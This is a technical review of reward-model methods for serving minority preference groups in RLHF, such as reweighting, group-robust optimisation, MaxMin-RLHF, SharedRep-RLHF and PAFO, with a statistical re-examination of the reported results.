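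Another option is to add more agreeing pairs, for instance by including each one four times. This stops a few disagreements from dominating a batch, but how well it corrects the target depends on P. With the inverse weight and P = 0.2, four copies of each agreeing pair cancel the disagreeing pair's weight of 4, and the model learns Q. With P = 0.4, a disagreeing pair has a weight of only 1.5, so the four copies outweigh it. If 60% of the subgroup prefers A, the model learns a probability of 0.36 for A and ranks B first.

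Weights that ignore the label avoid this difficulty. The uncertainty method in the noise table gives more weight to images the first model is unsure about, whether or not it agrees with their labels. Oh and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, such examples are no more likely than average to be mislabelled. A developer could similarly give more weight to preference pairs with P near 0.5. Like selecting pairs by P, this would keep Q as the target but teach the model less about the global model's confident mistakes.

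Another option is to correct the labels before up-weighting anything. Stromberg and colleagues replace each label with the majority label among the most similar examples (the last row of the noise table). This works when the classes form well-separated clusters and the errors are random. Preferences may meet neither condition, and the majority vote could overwrite the labels of a minority within the subgroup. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) up-weights only mistakes that a simple rule can pick out, because scattered errors follow no such rule. A simple rule might pick out a preference among Canadians for non-committal answers to political questions, but it would also pick out a coordinated campaign.

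The most direct safeguard is to have several people from the subgroup judge a pair before giving it extra weight. In the example where annotators flip 15% of labels and everyone prefers A, a majority vote of three raises the learned probability for A from 0.39 to 0.63. Voting is less effective when the subgroup is really divided. With P at 0.2 and Q at 0.3, the inverse weight on a three-person majority label still gives A a probability of 0.52, and a five-person majority lowers it to 0.44. *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning* (Cheng and Duchi, 2025) gives theoretical support for combining labels, showing that methods using aggregated labels can still converge to the best classifier when the training loss is slightly wrong for the task, while standard methods using raw labels can fail.

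Checking only the pairs with the largest weights would be manageable, since an average country in the Oh experiment has roughly 190 training pairs with g below 0.1. But rechecking only disagreements would leave mistaken labels in the data whenever they happen to agree with the global model.

A random sample of both agreeing and disagreeing pairs avoids that bias and can serve as a trusted set. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) sets each training example's weight by its influence on a small set of carefully labelled examples. With up to 40% of the other labels flipped, worst-group accuracy fell only slightly. Most correctly labelled minority examples got more weight than the rest, and almost all the mislabelled ones got a weight close to zero. For a Canadian reward model, the trusted set would be pairs that several Canadians had judged,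 and a disagreement would gain weight only if it helped predict their choices.

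## Giving a whole group more weight

A developer who knows which annotators are Canadian can multiply the loss on every Canadian pair by the same number. This doesn't require a global model to score the pairs, because Canadians get the same weight whether or not they agree with everyone else. The Waterbirds experiments suggest this could help, since most of the benefit there came from giving certain groups more weight. Group weights only make sense for a model that learns from several groups. Each country model in the Oh experiment learns from one country's pairs, so there is no other group to weigh them against.

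### Group weights and pair weights compared

Suppose a reward model learns from labels on two prompts, each with answers A and B. Canadians supply 100 labels on each prompt and everyone else supplies 900. On the first prompt, all Canadians prefer B and everyone else prefers A. On the second, everyone prefers A. The global model ranks A first on both, and all annotators flip 15% of their labels by mistake. On the first prompt, 220 labels favour B, but 135 of those (61%) are mistakes by the majority.

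The table shows the probability the model would learn to assign to A if it had plentiful data in these proportions and its input did not identify who was asking.

| Weighting | Prompt that divides the groups | Prompt on which everyone prefers A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Disagreeing pairs count 3.5 times | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Disagreeing pairs count 6 times | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Canadian pairs count 9 times | 0.50 | 0.85 |
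| Canadian pairs count 20 times | 0.37 | 0.85 |

A pair weight of 6 ranks B first where Canadians prefer it, but also where no group prefers it. A group weight can't reverse a ranking that every group shares, because it multiplies that group's labels for A and for B by the same amount.

Group weights therefore work better than pair weights when a minority is consistent, its members can be identified in the data, and most disagreements on individual pairs are mistakes. If Canadians were evenly split on the first prompt, even a very large group weight would only move the model towards 0.50. If the real disagreements cut across countries, weighting by country would miss many of the people who disagree.

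The added weight makes the model worse for the majority. In the last row, the model ranks B first for everyone, including the 900 people who prefer A. The weights also make the estimates noisier. If 100 of 1,000 labels count nine times each, the effective sample size is only 360, by the usual formula (the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights).

A model that receives the annotator's country along with the prompt can avoid the conflict. It can learn 0.15 for Canadians and 0.85 for everyone else, regardless of the group weights. The weights then affect only how much each group influences the parts of the model that all groups share.

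### Letting the loss set the weights

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method that sets group weights during training, so a developer doesn't have to pick them by hand. (Its abbreviation, GRPO, also stands for group relative policy optimization, an unrelated and better-known algorithm.) The method requires a group label on every training pair and adds the group's name to the prompt. It aims to minimize the highest average loss of any group. Ramesh and colleagues train a language model directly with DPO, but they derive this goal from a reward model's ranking loss, so it applies to reward models too.

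Each training step draws a pair at random from the whole dataset. The algorithm then updates the weight of that pair's group:

new weight = old weight × exp(η × loss × N / n),

where N is the number of pairs in the dataset, n is the number from that group, and η is a step size. It rescales all the group weights so that they add up to one. Finally, it adjusts the model to lower the pair's loss, multiplying the usual adjustment by the new group weight and by N / n.

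For example, suppose 100 of 1,000 pairs come from Canadians, the starting weights are 0.5 for Canadians and 0.5 for everyone else, and η is 0.01. The step draws the Nietzsche pair, and the model gives the Canadian's choice a probability of 0.20. The loss is 1.61 and N / n is 10, so the algorithm multiplies the Canadian weight by e^0.161, or 1.17. After rescaling, the weights are 0.54 and 0.46. The algorithm then multiplies the pair's usual pull on the rewards, 0.80, by 0.54 and by 10, which gives 4.3.

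Suppose the step had instead drawn a majority pair to which the model gave a probability of 0.80. Its loss is 0.22 and N / n is 1.11, so the majority's weight would have risen only from 0.5 to 0.5006, and the pull would have been 0.11. Canadian pairs come up in only one step in ten, but the factor N / n makes up for that exactly, so how fast a group's weight grows depends on its average loss and not on its size. If those two losses were the groups' averages and stayed constant for 100 steps, the Canadian weight would reach 0.80.

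The paper's algorithm defines the loss as log σ, without the minus sign. Taken literally, this would shift weight away from the groups with the highest loss, the opposite of what the text describes, so the sign is worth checking before implementing the algorithm.

Ramesh and colleagues tested the method on simulated groups and on survey answers. In the simulations, they compared it with a simpler correction that weights each pair inversely to the size of its group. When the groups were equally large but had different preferences, the simpler correction had no effect, while the adaptive weights still lowered the highest group loss. For the survey test, they fine-tuned a small language model, Gemma-2B, on GlobalOpinionQA questions from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using a squared-error loss in place of DPO's. The method gave the worst-served country a lower loss and higher accuracy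 than ordinary training did, and it narrowed the gap in loss between the best- and worst-served countries.

Training gave more weight to two countries for which the model had performed poorly from the start. These were Egypt and Japan, if the paper numbers the countries in the order it lists them. Japan had the most questions of the five countries, so the group the model performs worst for need not be the smallest.

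The survey test was well suited to group weights because it removed all disagreement within each country. It used the country's most popular option as the preferred answer and another option, chosen at random, as the rejected one. In PRISM, annotators from the same country sometimes disagree.

### What the worst-case goal aims at

Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that protecting the worst-served group may be too conservative and lower average performance. A short calculation, not in their paper, shows how much average performance can fall when a model can't tell the groups apart.

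Return to the invented example in which 30% of Canadians prefer A, against 86% of everybody else. If the model gives A a probability of s, the average loss of a group in which a share Q prefers A is

−Q ln s − (1 − Q) ln(1 − s).

The pooled model's 0.80 gives Canadians an average loss of 1.19 and everyone else 0.42. Setting s = 0.50 minimizes the higher of the two losses, and both groups then have a loss of 0.69. This lowers the Canadians' loss by 0.50 and raises the majority's by 0.28, but the resulting model scores the two answers equally, so neither group gets the ranking it wants.

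Suppose that 60% of Canadians prefer A. Both groups then rank A first. The worst-case goal sets s at 0.60, the Canadian share, however large the majority is. When groups rank two answers the same way, the most evenly divided group determines the result, because its loss is the hardest to reduce. A group may look divided only because its annotators make more mistakes.

Ramesh and colleagues add the group's name to the prompt, which lets a flexible model learn each group's own share. But even after the model has learned everything it can about a divided group, that group still has the highest loss, so it keeps gaining weight. They offer a setting that trades worst-case against average performance, but leave open how to choose it. They also say that the method has little advantage when groups are similar in size and equally hard to learn.

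### A reward model for each group

Chakraborty and colleagues, whose proof about pooled preferences appeared earlier, also developed MaxMin-RLHF. This method fits a separate reward model to each group and brings the groups together only when it trains the assistant.

The developer has to know which choices came from the same person and set the number of groups in advance, but doesn't need group labels. The method starts with one reward model per group and assigns each person to the model that gives their choices the highest combined probability. Suppose one model gives a person's three choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and another gives them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. The products are 0.34 and 0.18, so the person joins the first model's group. The method then retrains each model on its group's choices and repeats the process until the groups stop changing.

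To train the assistant, the method calculates the average reward that each group's model gives to the assistant's current answers. It updates the assistant to raise the reward from the model of the group with the lowest average, then compares the groups again.

In the large experiment, GPT-4 simulated annotators with opposing preferences and also judged the results. The table compares MaxMin-RLHF with assistants trained on a single reward model. Accuracy is for one of the three datasets. The win rates, averaged here over all three, show how often GPT-4 preferred an assistant's answer to the untuned model's.

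| Training | Reward accuracy, majority | Reward accuracy, minority | Win rate, majority | Win rate, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward, groups 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| Single reward, groups 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 56.3% | 48.2% |
| Single reward, groups 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Single reward, groups 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.0% | 45.4% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | – | – | 56.6% | 57.2% |

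With a single reward model, the minority's accuracy falls below chance once the majority is twice as large. The developer might not notice, because if the training and test data both had a ten-to-one mix, overall accuracy would be 69%, slightly higher than the 68.6% for equal groups.

MaxMin-RLHF raised the minority's win rate, apparently without lowering the majority's. The evidence is limited because each test used only 50 prompts, so each prompt accounts for two percentage points. The MaxMin-RLHF reward models also appear to have been trained on equal numbers of users from each group, so the fairest comparison is with the 1:1 row, where the minority's lead is about four points instead of twelve.

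The majority's loss also depends on whether the preferences conflict. In the film-review experiment they didn't have to conflict, because a review can be both positive and short. The Nietzsche answers are harder to reconcile. If one group's reward is 1 for answer A and 0 for answer B, and the other group's is the reverse, the assistant that does best by the worse-off group gives each answer half the time. The majority would then get its preferred answer half the time, instead of almost always.

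Rewards are also technically difficult to compare across groups. Adding ten to every reward in the Canadian model would leave its predictions unchanged, but Canadians would probably never again count as the worst-served group. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2026) deals with this by assuming that every group's reward is a linear function of the same features. A developer with independently trained reward models would have to put their scores on a common scale before comparing them.

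### When the group is small

A separate reward model gives a minority its own scores, but it must learn them from that minority's preference pairs alone. Mukherjee and colleagues identify this as the main weakness of MaxMin-RLHF. The bound on a group's estimation error shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs from that group. If a group supplies 100 of 10,000 pairs, its bound is about ten times as large as it would be with all 10,000. MaxMin-RLHF then trains the assistant for the worst-served group using an unreliable estimate of what that group wants.

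SharedRep-RLHF learns a set of shared features from everyone's preference pairs and gives each group its own weighting of them. In a test on film reviews, the majority preferred short reviews, while the minority gave brevity a weight of 30% and positive sentiment 70%. If the model has learned both features from the whole dataset, it has to estimate only one number from the minority's pairs, because the two weights add up to one. The reward model has a shared layer followed by a separate output for each group. The developer must know each annotator's group or find the groups by clustering first.

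The paper's error bound for this method depends on the size of the whole dataset, even for the smallest group. As stated, the bound would also cover a group that supplied no labels. That cannot be right, because other people's choices don't reveal how that group mixes the features. Sharing the features reduces the number of pairs a minority needs, but the minority still needs some.

The second test used school mathematics problems. The majority mostly valued brevity, while the minority mostly valued answers that use guiding questions. The table gives the trained assistant's average score by the minority's true standard. An assistant trained on the true rewards scored 0.81 on reviews and 0.41 on mathematics.

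| Minority's share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Sharing features helped at every minority share on reviews, and at minority shares up to 10% on mathematics. Above that, separate models did better, which makes sense if the minority then has enough pairs of its own and the shared features restrict what its model can express. Mukherjee and colleagues claim a gain of up to 20% in win rate, based on the mathematics result at a 5% minority share. There, SharedRep-RLHF beat the assistant trained on true rewards on 25% of prompts, compared with 5% for MaxMin-RLHF. At a 20% minority share, MaxMin-RLHF led by 32% to 23%.

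The MaxMin-RLHF mathematics scores don't rise steadily with the minority's share of the data. A 1% share gave a better result than 5% or 10%, so differences between training runs may account for part of the gaps. The comparison leaves out the majority's scores, so it doesn't show whether the minority's gains made results worse for the majority.

According to the theory, the data needed to identify the worst-served group grows with the inverse fourth power of a measure of its distance from the next group, so halving that measure requires sixteen times as much data. Under the paper's assumptions, the worst-served group is the one whose ideal assistant would vary its answers most. This resembles the earlier calculation, in which the most evenly divided group determined the result. A method that protects the group with the lowest reward may therefore protect the people with the weakest preferences,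 who are not necessarily those whom pooling has neglected.

### Working without group labels

If nobody has recorded which group each person belongs to, a developer can try to infer the groups from people's choices, as MaxMin-RLHF does. In its experiment, clustering put every simulated user in the right group after four rounds, but those users were designed to have sharply different preferences.

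Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, also test clustering on simulated raters. Their method, PA-RLHF, describes each rater by the average content and length of the answers they preferred, sorts the raters into three clusters, and trains a small reward model for each cluster. The 60 raters made 971 comparisons. Each preferred concise, detailed or technical answers and followed that preference 80% to 85% of the time.

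| Group, as the paper labels it | One pooled reward model | PA-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Minority (mode 0) | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| Majority (mode 1) | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| Minority (mode 2) | 40.3% | 73.1% |
| All raters | 46.9% | 67.9% |
| Gap between best and worst | 15.9 points | 9.6 points |

Every group gained, including the one labelled the majority, but each group had exactly 20 raters, so there was no majority. The experiment shows what can happen when a single model pools three equally weighted, conflicting preferences, not what happens to a small group. The pooled model also did worse than guessing, which makes a 21-point improvement easier to achieve.

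The narrower gap is weak evidence of fairness. The group that the pooled model served best was the one PA-RLHF served worst. The test set held a quarter of the raters, or roughly 80 comparisons per group, so each accuracy has a margin of error of about ten points and the remaining gap could be due to chance. The clusters also matched the true groups only partly, scoring 0.44 on an index where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is what random assignment would give. The method needs some of a new rater's choices to assign that rater to a cluster, and the paper does not report whether it excluded those choices from scoring.

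Groups found without labels may not differ in the way the developer assumes. *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Pang and Kawahara, 2025) studied people who rated an emotional-support conversation as it went along. It defined the minority as users who gave high ratings no more than 60% of the time. Both groups rated emotional responses more highly than practical or informational ones, so the minority differed partly in how generously it rated. If a generous rater and a strict one ranked two answers the same way, a preference pair would record the same winner for both.

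*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) does not use groups. For each training batch, its method chooses the weights that maximize the batch's loss, within a limit ρ on how far the weights may move from equality. In a batch of ten, every pair starts with a tenth of the weight. With ρ at 0.2, the method moves all the weight from the two pairs with the lowest loss to the pair with the highest loss, which then has three times its original weight.

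This is a form of pair-level up-weighting that uses the model in training as the judge instead of a fixed global model. It also gives mistaken labels extra weight, but the limit restricts the effect. If 80% of labels favoured A on every prompt, the calculation used for the Canadians gives a learned probability of 0.60 at ρ = 0.2 and 0.50 at ρ = 0.3 or above. For a minority that preferred B, A's lead would shrink or disappear, but B would never rank first.

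On RewardBench, the general benchmark, a reward model trained without these weights scored 72.3% on average, against 72.9% at ρ = 0.2, each with a standard error of about half a point. Accuracy on reasoning rose from 66.8% to 71.4%, while accuracy on difficult chat questions fell from 45.0% to 42.5%. Larger limits sharply lowered the average, to 61.0% at ρ = 0.4 and 46.4% at ρ = 1. Mandal and colleagues designed the method for cases where the prompts change after training. Their main tests don't measure accuracy for any minority of annotators, so it is unknown how much the method would help a minority or hurt a majority.

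### Training a specialist first

Group weights make the minority and the majority compete for influence over the same model. Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, try to avoid this by training a specialist for each group and then combining the specialists. (This is not the team behind Group Preference Optimization, the method that Oh and colleagues compared with SCPO.)

PAFO starts with a personalised reward model trained on everyone's preference pairs, which takes the user's identity and past choices as part of its input. The majority's preferences dominate this model, so it serves as the majority's specialist. PAFO then fine-tunes a copy on a minority's pairs alone to produce that minority's specialist. The final model starts from a minority specialist and trains on everyone's pairs. For each pair, it learns to reproduce the preference probability given by the relevant group's specialist,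 while also fitting the annotator's actual choice. PAFO requires group labels only during training, but the finished model still needs the user's identity and history.

The experiments used two datasets. In Personal-LLM, the minority is the 15% of users whose preferences have the least support among other users. In DSP, each user has one of five preference types, and the minority is the three types that each have 5% of users. The table shows accuracy for both groups.

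| Reward model | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| Personalised | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| Personalised, minority pairs up-weighted | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| Personalised, then fine-tuned on minority pairs only | 86.7% | 74.5% | 82.7% | 49.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

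Compared with the personalised model, PAFO raised minority accuracy by almost five points on both datasets without lowering majority accuracy. Ordinary group weights raised minority accuracy by about three points. They lowered majority accuracy by two points on DSP but raised it slightly on Personal-LLM. Zhao and colleagues describe existing fairness methods as trading one group's accuracy for another's, which is true of the DSP result but not the Personal-LLM one. PAFO improved minority accuracy by less than two points over ordinary weighting on either dataset, and it requires training several models instead of one.

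Fine-tuning specialist models on minority pairs alone raised minority accuracy by 16 points on Personal-LLM and 13 on DSP. PAFO achieved only about a third of that gain. But the specialists' majority accuracy fell by 15 points on Personal-LLM and by 29 on DSP, where it was no better than guessing.

That drawback rules out the specialist as a model for everyone, but it doesn't matter to a developer building a reward model only for the minority. The specialist is a subgroup reward model made by plain fine-tuning, without weighting or filtering. Its large gain depends partly on how the datasets define a minority. People in the DSP groups share a preference type by construction, whereas people from the same country may share little besides where they live.

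## The treatments compared on the same data

Oh and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each of seven countries under each treatment and tested them all on the same PRISM pairs. The table gives the averages for the OpenAssistant model. The figures for agreeing pairs are averages of each country's value, calculated from the identity that links the three accuracies. The last column is the mean of the two columns before it, so it shows how the treatments would rank if agreeing and disagreeing pairs counted equally.

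| Treatment | Overall accuracy | Disagreement accuracy | Agreement accuracy (calculated) | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global model, unmodified | 58.55% | 0% | 100% | 50.0% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 62.12% | 27.37% | 87% | 57.0% |
| Agreement-removing filter only | 46.87% | 63.01% | 36% | 49.5% |
| Up-weighting (inverse weight) | 56.62% | 46.70% | 64% | 55.3% |
| Down-weighting | 61.13% | 18.21% | 92% | 54.9% |
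| Filter and down-weighting | 62.72% | 40.57% | 78% | 59.4% |
| Filter and down-weighting, tuned | 63.42% | 28.69% | 88% | 58.2% |

The four best treatments differ by at most 2.3 points in overall accuracy, but they rank different pairs correctly. Down-weighting corrects 18% of the global model's mismatches with the annotators, and adding the filter raises that to 41%. But the filter also raises the share of correct rankings that training overturns from 8% to 22%, which cancels most of the gain.

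Oh and colleagues report that SCPO beats fine-tuning on all the pairs in six of the seven countries, but that count takes the best of SCPO's three versions in each country. Down-weighting alone beats fine-tuning in two countries, the untuned combination in three and the tuned combination in five. If all four methods were equally good and ranked at random in each country, the best SCPO version would still beat fine-tuning in six or more countries about 45% of the time.

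### Rankings under a different mix of pairs

If the two kinds of pair count equally, the untuned combination moves ahead of the tuned one, up-weighting moves ahead of down-weighting, and the unmodified global model falls from fifth place to sixth. On this measure, a model scores 50% if it keeps every global ranking, reverses every one or guesses at random. A score above 50% means training reversed a larger share of the mismatches than of the matches. The filter on its own is the only treatment that does not score above 50%.

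Counting the two kinds of pair equally helps detect indiscriminate reversal, but it is the wrong way to measure how well a model predicts a country's choices, since only 41% of the test pairs are disagreeing ones. The best treatment depends on that share. If each treatment kept its average accuracy on each kind of pair as the share changed, down-weighting would beat plain fine-tuning when fewer than 35% of pairs were disagreeing, and the untuned combination would beat plain fine-tuning when more than 39% were.

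The share of disagreeing pairs ranges from 36% in South Africa to 48% in Mexico, and the results by country roughly track it. Down-weighting beats plain fine-tuning by 3.0 points in South Africa but loses by 4.1 in Mexico, where the untuned combination wins by 6.7. Seven countries are too few to establish a rule. But a developer can measure the share before training, and when it is high, fewer of the global model's rankings are worth preserving.

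Overall accuracy can hide differences between models. On Chile's 462 test pairs, up-weighting and plain fine-tuning both score 60.03%. But up-weighting scores 17 points higher on the 210 disagreeing pairs, getting about 37 more right, and gets about 37 more of the 252 agreeing pairs wrong. The two models therefore differ on at least 73 pairs. If labelling mistakes are equally likely on every pair, they don't break the tie, because they distort both models' accuracy by the same amount.

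Accuracy alone doesn't give a developer a reason to choose one of these two Chilean models over the other. The up-weighted model might suit someone looking for topics on which Chileans depart from the global model. But someone training an assistant would also have to consider the size of the reward gaps, which the inverse weight tends to exaggerate where a country departs from the global model. The untuned combination makes a better trade-off in Chile than either model. Compared with plain fine-tuning, it gets about 24 more disagreeing pairs right and about 19 fewer agreeing pairs right.

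### The larger model

The order changes with Tülu-3-8B. The unmodified model averages 62.55%, plain fine-tuning 62.86% and down-weighting 63.01%. Down-weighting's 0.15-point lead over plain fine-tuning depends on giving each country equal weight. If each pair counts equally instead, both methods rank about 1,451 of the 2,265 pairs correctly, only seven more than the unmodified model.

Oh and colleagues write that their weighted loss gives the best results for most countries with Tülu. Down-weighting alone comes first in three of the seven countries, so the claim holds only if the filtered versions are also counted. On average, the filtered versions score 61.36% untuned and 61.79% tuned, both worse than leaving the model alone.

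Up-weighting scores 5.5 points lower than plain fine-tuning with OpenAssistant but only 1.1 points lower with Tülu. The filter without weights does badly with both models. The paper has no table of disagreement accuracy for Tülu, so readers can't tell whether Tülu's similar averages also reflect large gains on one kind of pair offset by large losses on the other.

### How large a difference the test can detect

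The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n independent pairs is √(p(1 − p) / n). At 60% accuracy, this is 2.3 points for Chile's 462 pairs and 4.4 points for Mexico's 122. The published error bars are often far smaller because, as *Multi-Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* notes, they reflect only variation from the order of the training data. For plain fine-tuning in Chile, the published error bar is 0.14 points.

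The pairs are not independent either. Each person's ratings reflect that person's tastes, and the six pairs from an opening turn are based on only four scores. A reward model that misjudges one of those four replies can get three pairs wrong. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured the effect of such grouping on three language-model tests whose questions come in related sets, such as several questions about one passage. Standard errors that accounted for the grouping were 1.1, 1.9 and 3.1 times those that assumed independence.

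Kirk and colleagues allowed for this by grouping the data by participant when they analysed PRISM's topics. They recruited about 65 people living in Chile and nearly 70 in Mexico, so a 15% test group should contain about ten people from each. But PRISM's totals work out to roughly 40 pairs per participant, so about three people would normally supply 122 pairs. On either estimate, the Mexican result depends on very few people.

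Comparing two models on the same pairs is more precise than these figures suggest, because pairs that both models get right or both get wrong add no noise to the difference. For this reason, Miller recommends calculating the standard error from the pair-by-pair differences. The paper does not report pair-by-pair results, but its published accuracies imply that plain fine-tuning and the untuned combination differ on at least 10% of pairs. Even at that minimum, the standard error of the difference between their seven-country averages is about 0.7 points, larger than the difference itself (0.6).

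Another approach is to treat each country's difference from plain fine-tuning as a single observation. No participant belongs to two countries, so this avoids the problem of grouped pairs. The table gives the average difference in percentage points and a 95% interval, calculated from the published accuracies. The intervals are approximate because there are only seven observations.

| Treatment, compared with plain fine-tuning | OpenAssistant | 95% interval | Tülu | 95% interval |
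|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global model, unmodified | −3.6 | −7.1 to 0.0 | −0.3 | −2.1 to 1.4 |
| Agreement-removing filter only | −15.2 | −21.9 to −8.6 | −23.8 | −33.8 to −13.7 |
| Up-weighting (inverse weight) | −5.5 | −10.5 to −0.5 | −1.1 | −2.7 to 0.5 |
| Down-weighting | −1.0 | −3.2 to 1.2 | +0.1 | −2.2 to 2.4 |
| Filter and down-weighting | +0.6 | −2.1 to 3.3 | −1.5 | −4.4 to 1.4 |
| Filter and down-weighting, tuned | +1.3 | 0.1 to 2.5 | −1.1 | −4.0 to 1.8 |

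The table makes twelve comparisons, and some would probably look significant by chance. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models and tested every pair at the usual 5% level. At least one false difference appeared in 19% of the simulations. In a test of six real models on 1,497 shared questions, five of the fifteen differences were significant before correcting for multiple comparisons and three were significant afterwards.

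The Bonferroni correction, the simplest one, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. After this correction, only the two results for the filter without weights remain significant. The evidence suggests, but not conclusively, that the inverse weight lowers OpenAssistant's accuracy, and most of the loss comes from South Africa, Australia and Israel. The experiment does not establish whether any version of SCPO is better or worse than plain fine-tuning.

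The effect on disagreement accuracy is much clearer. In all seven countries, down-weighting scores lowest on disagreeing pairs, followed in ascending order by plain fine-tuning, the untuned combination and the filter alone. Adjacent treatments in this order differ by at least 3.5 points. If two treatments were equally good, the same one would come out ahead in all seven countries only one time in 64. The experiment is therefore better evidence of which pairs each treatment gets right than of which treatment is most accurate overall.

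### The lead over plain fine-tuning

Tuned SCPO has the strongest evidence of an improvement, because its OpenAssistant interval just excludes zero. But Oh and colleagues chose its settings at or near the peaks of sweeps scored on the same test pairs. Retraining with new random seeds doesn't correct for this, because the same few participants influenced both the choice of settings and the final score. In the cut-off sweep, the average was 62.5% at 0.6, 63.7% at 0.7 and 61.9% at 0.8. If the peak at 0.7 is partly luck, the mean of the three (62.7%) may be a fairer estimate, and it would cut the lead over plain fine-tuning to about 0.6 points.

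The untuned combination doesn't have this problem, but its lead depends on Mexico, where it ranks about eight more pairs correctly than plain fine-tuning. Without Mexico, plain fine-tuning leads by 0.4 points on average. If every pair counts equally, the two are nearly tied, with about 1,406 correct for the combination and 1,404 for plain fine-tuning.

The paper also reports two different results for the untuned settings, a cut-off of 0.5 with β at 1. The average is 62.72% in the main comparison and 60.98% in the sweep. Israel falls from 64.32%, with an error bar of half a point, to 59.15%, while Canada rises from 64.45% to 67.92%. Oh and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. A different learning rate or an unreported change in the training could account for it, but the published error bars understate how much the results can vary. If the sweep average is right, plain fine-tuning leads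 the untuned combination by 1.1 points.

### The survey results

The improvement looks much larger on GlobalOpinionQA. The table shows how similar the rewards are to each country's survey answers, with 100 being a perfect match. Group Preference Optimization is the competing method from Zhao, Dang and Grover.

| Country | Global model (OpenAssistant) | Group Preference Optimization | SCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
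| Chile | 83.04 | 83.16 | 92.57 |
| Australia | 82.10 | 82.78 | 81.76 |
| Mexico | 83.97 | 83.42 | 92.53 |
| Canada | 82.85 | 83.73 | 91.87 |
| Average | 82.99 | 83.27 | 89.68 |

In the survey comparison, SCPO raises similarity by about nine points in three countries and lowers it slightly in Australia. These gains are much larger than any difference between SCPO and plain fine-tuning on PRISM, except the one in Mexico. But the survey comparison doesn't include plain fine-tuning, so the gains could come from training on a country's pairs in any form and are not evidence for weighting or filtering in particular.

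The choice of countries adds to the doubt. Oh and colleagues excluded New Zealand and Israel because plain fine-tuning beat SCPO there. The tuned version, added after the earlier draft, beats plain fine-tuning in Israel by 67.84% to 65.96%. Israel now qualifies by their own rule, but it is still missing from the survey figures, which are unchanged from the draft.

A change in reward scale could also explain much of the increase. At a cut-off of 0.5, every training label is the reverse of the global model's preference, so training starts by narrowing that model's reward gaps. Narrower gaps give a flatter distribution over the survey options, and in the invented example about Cuba, a flat distribution scored better than a confident, correct one. So a model could move several points closer to the survey shares without learning anything about Chile or Mexico.

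The missing comparison with a uniform distribution would help to rule this out, as would measuring how similar each country's model is to the other countries' answers. If the Chilean model also scored 92 against Canadian answers, the nine points would not reflect anything specific to Chile.

The headline gain of "up to 7 points over the baseline model" could refer to either of two comparisons. On PRISM, the largest gain over plain fine-tuning is 6.7 points, in Mexico, which has the fewest test pairs. On the survey, the average gain over the unmodified global model is also 6.7 points.

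### Replication and missing comparisons

Oh and colleagues presented the paper at a workshop of ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, and released their code. No one appears to have published an independent replication. The earlier draft reports identical OpenAssistant figures for the untuned treatments, so those figures come from the same runs and don't independently confirm the results.

*PRISM-X*, which brought back PRISM participants, is the closest later test with real people. Kirk and colleagues showed each participant an opening reply from each of four language models. Participants chose the individually tuned model 31.8% of the time, the one trained on everyone's pooled ratings 28.5%, the generic one 22.0%, and one with personal details in its prompt the rest of the time. The model trained on pooled ratings therefore achieved about two thirds of the individually tuned model's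 advantage over the generic one without using information about the individual.

This suggests a baseline that the country experiment lacks: a reward model fine-tuned on an equal number of PRISM pairs from other countries. If that model predicted Canadian choices as well as the Canadian one did, the 3.2-point gain from plain fine-tuning in Canada would reflect what PRISM's participants like in general. One such general preference may be for longer replies. In *PRISM-X*, every extra 100 characters in an opening reply multiplied the odds that a participant would choose it by 1.57, so a reward model that learned to favour longer replies might improve in all seven countries.

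In the same study, Kirk and colleagues compared each participant's ranking of the four conversations with the ranking implied by their own ratings. The two rankings agreed on about 78% of pairs, calculated from the published rank correlation. No treatment in the Oh experiment averages more than 64%. The comparison is loose, because participants gave both judgments in one sitting and about whole conversations. A country model also can't predict everyone, because personal tastes differ within a country. Even so, the differences between SCPO and plain fine-tuning are small compared with what both methods fail to predict.

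People's preferences seem to have changed little since 2023. When Kirk and colleagues showed participants the descriptions of good AI behaviour they had written that year, 92% said the descriptions still reflected their preferences. The age of the models is a bigger limitation. The answers participants rated came from 2023 models, and of the two reward models, Tülu-3 dates from 2024 and the OpenAssistant model is older. A current global model would probably make fewer obvious mistakes, such as the one in the Japanese example, so fine-tuning would have fewer mismatches to correct.

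All the ratings are also in English. CARB, the benchmark from Zhang and colleagues, covers several languages, but it tests cultural knowledge, so it couldn't replace ratings by Chileans in Spanish or Israelis in Hebrew.

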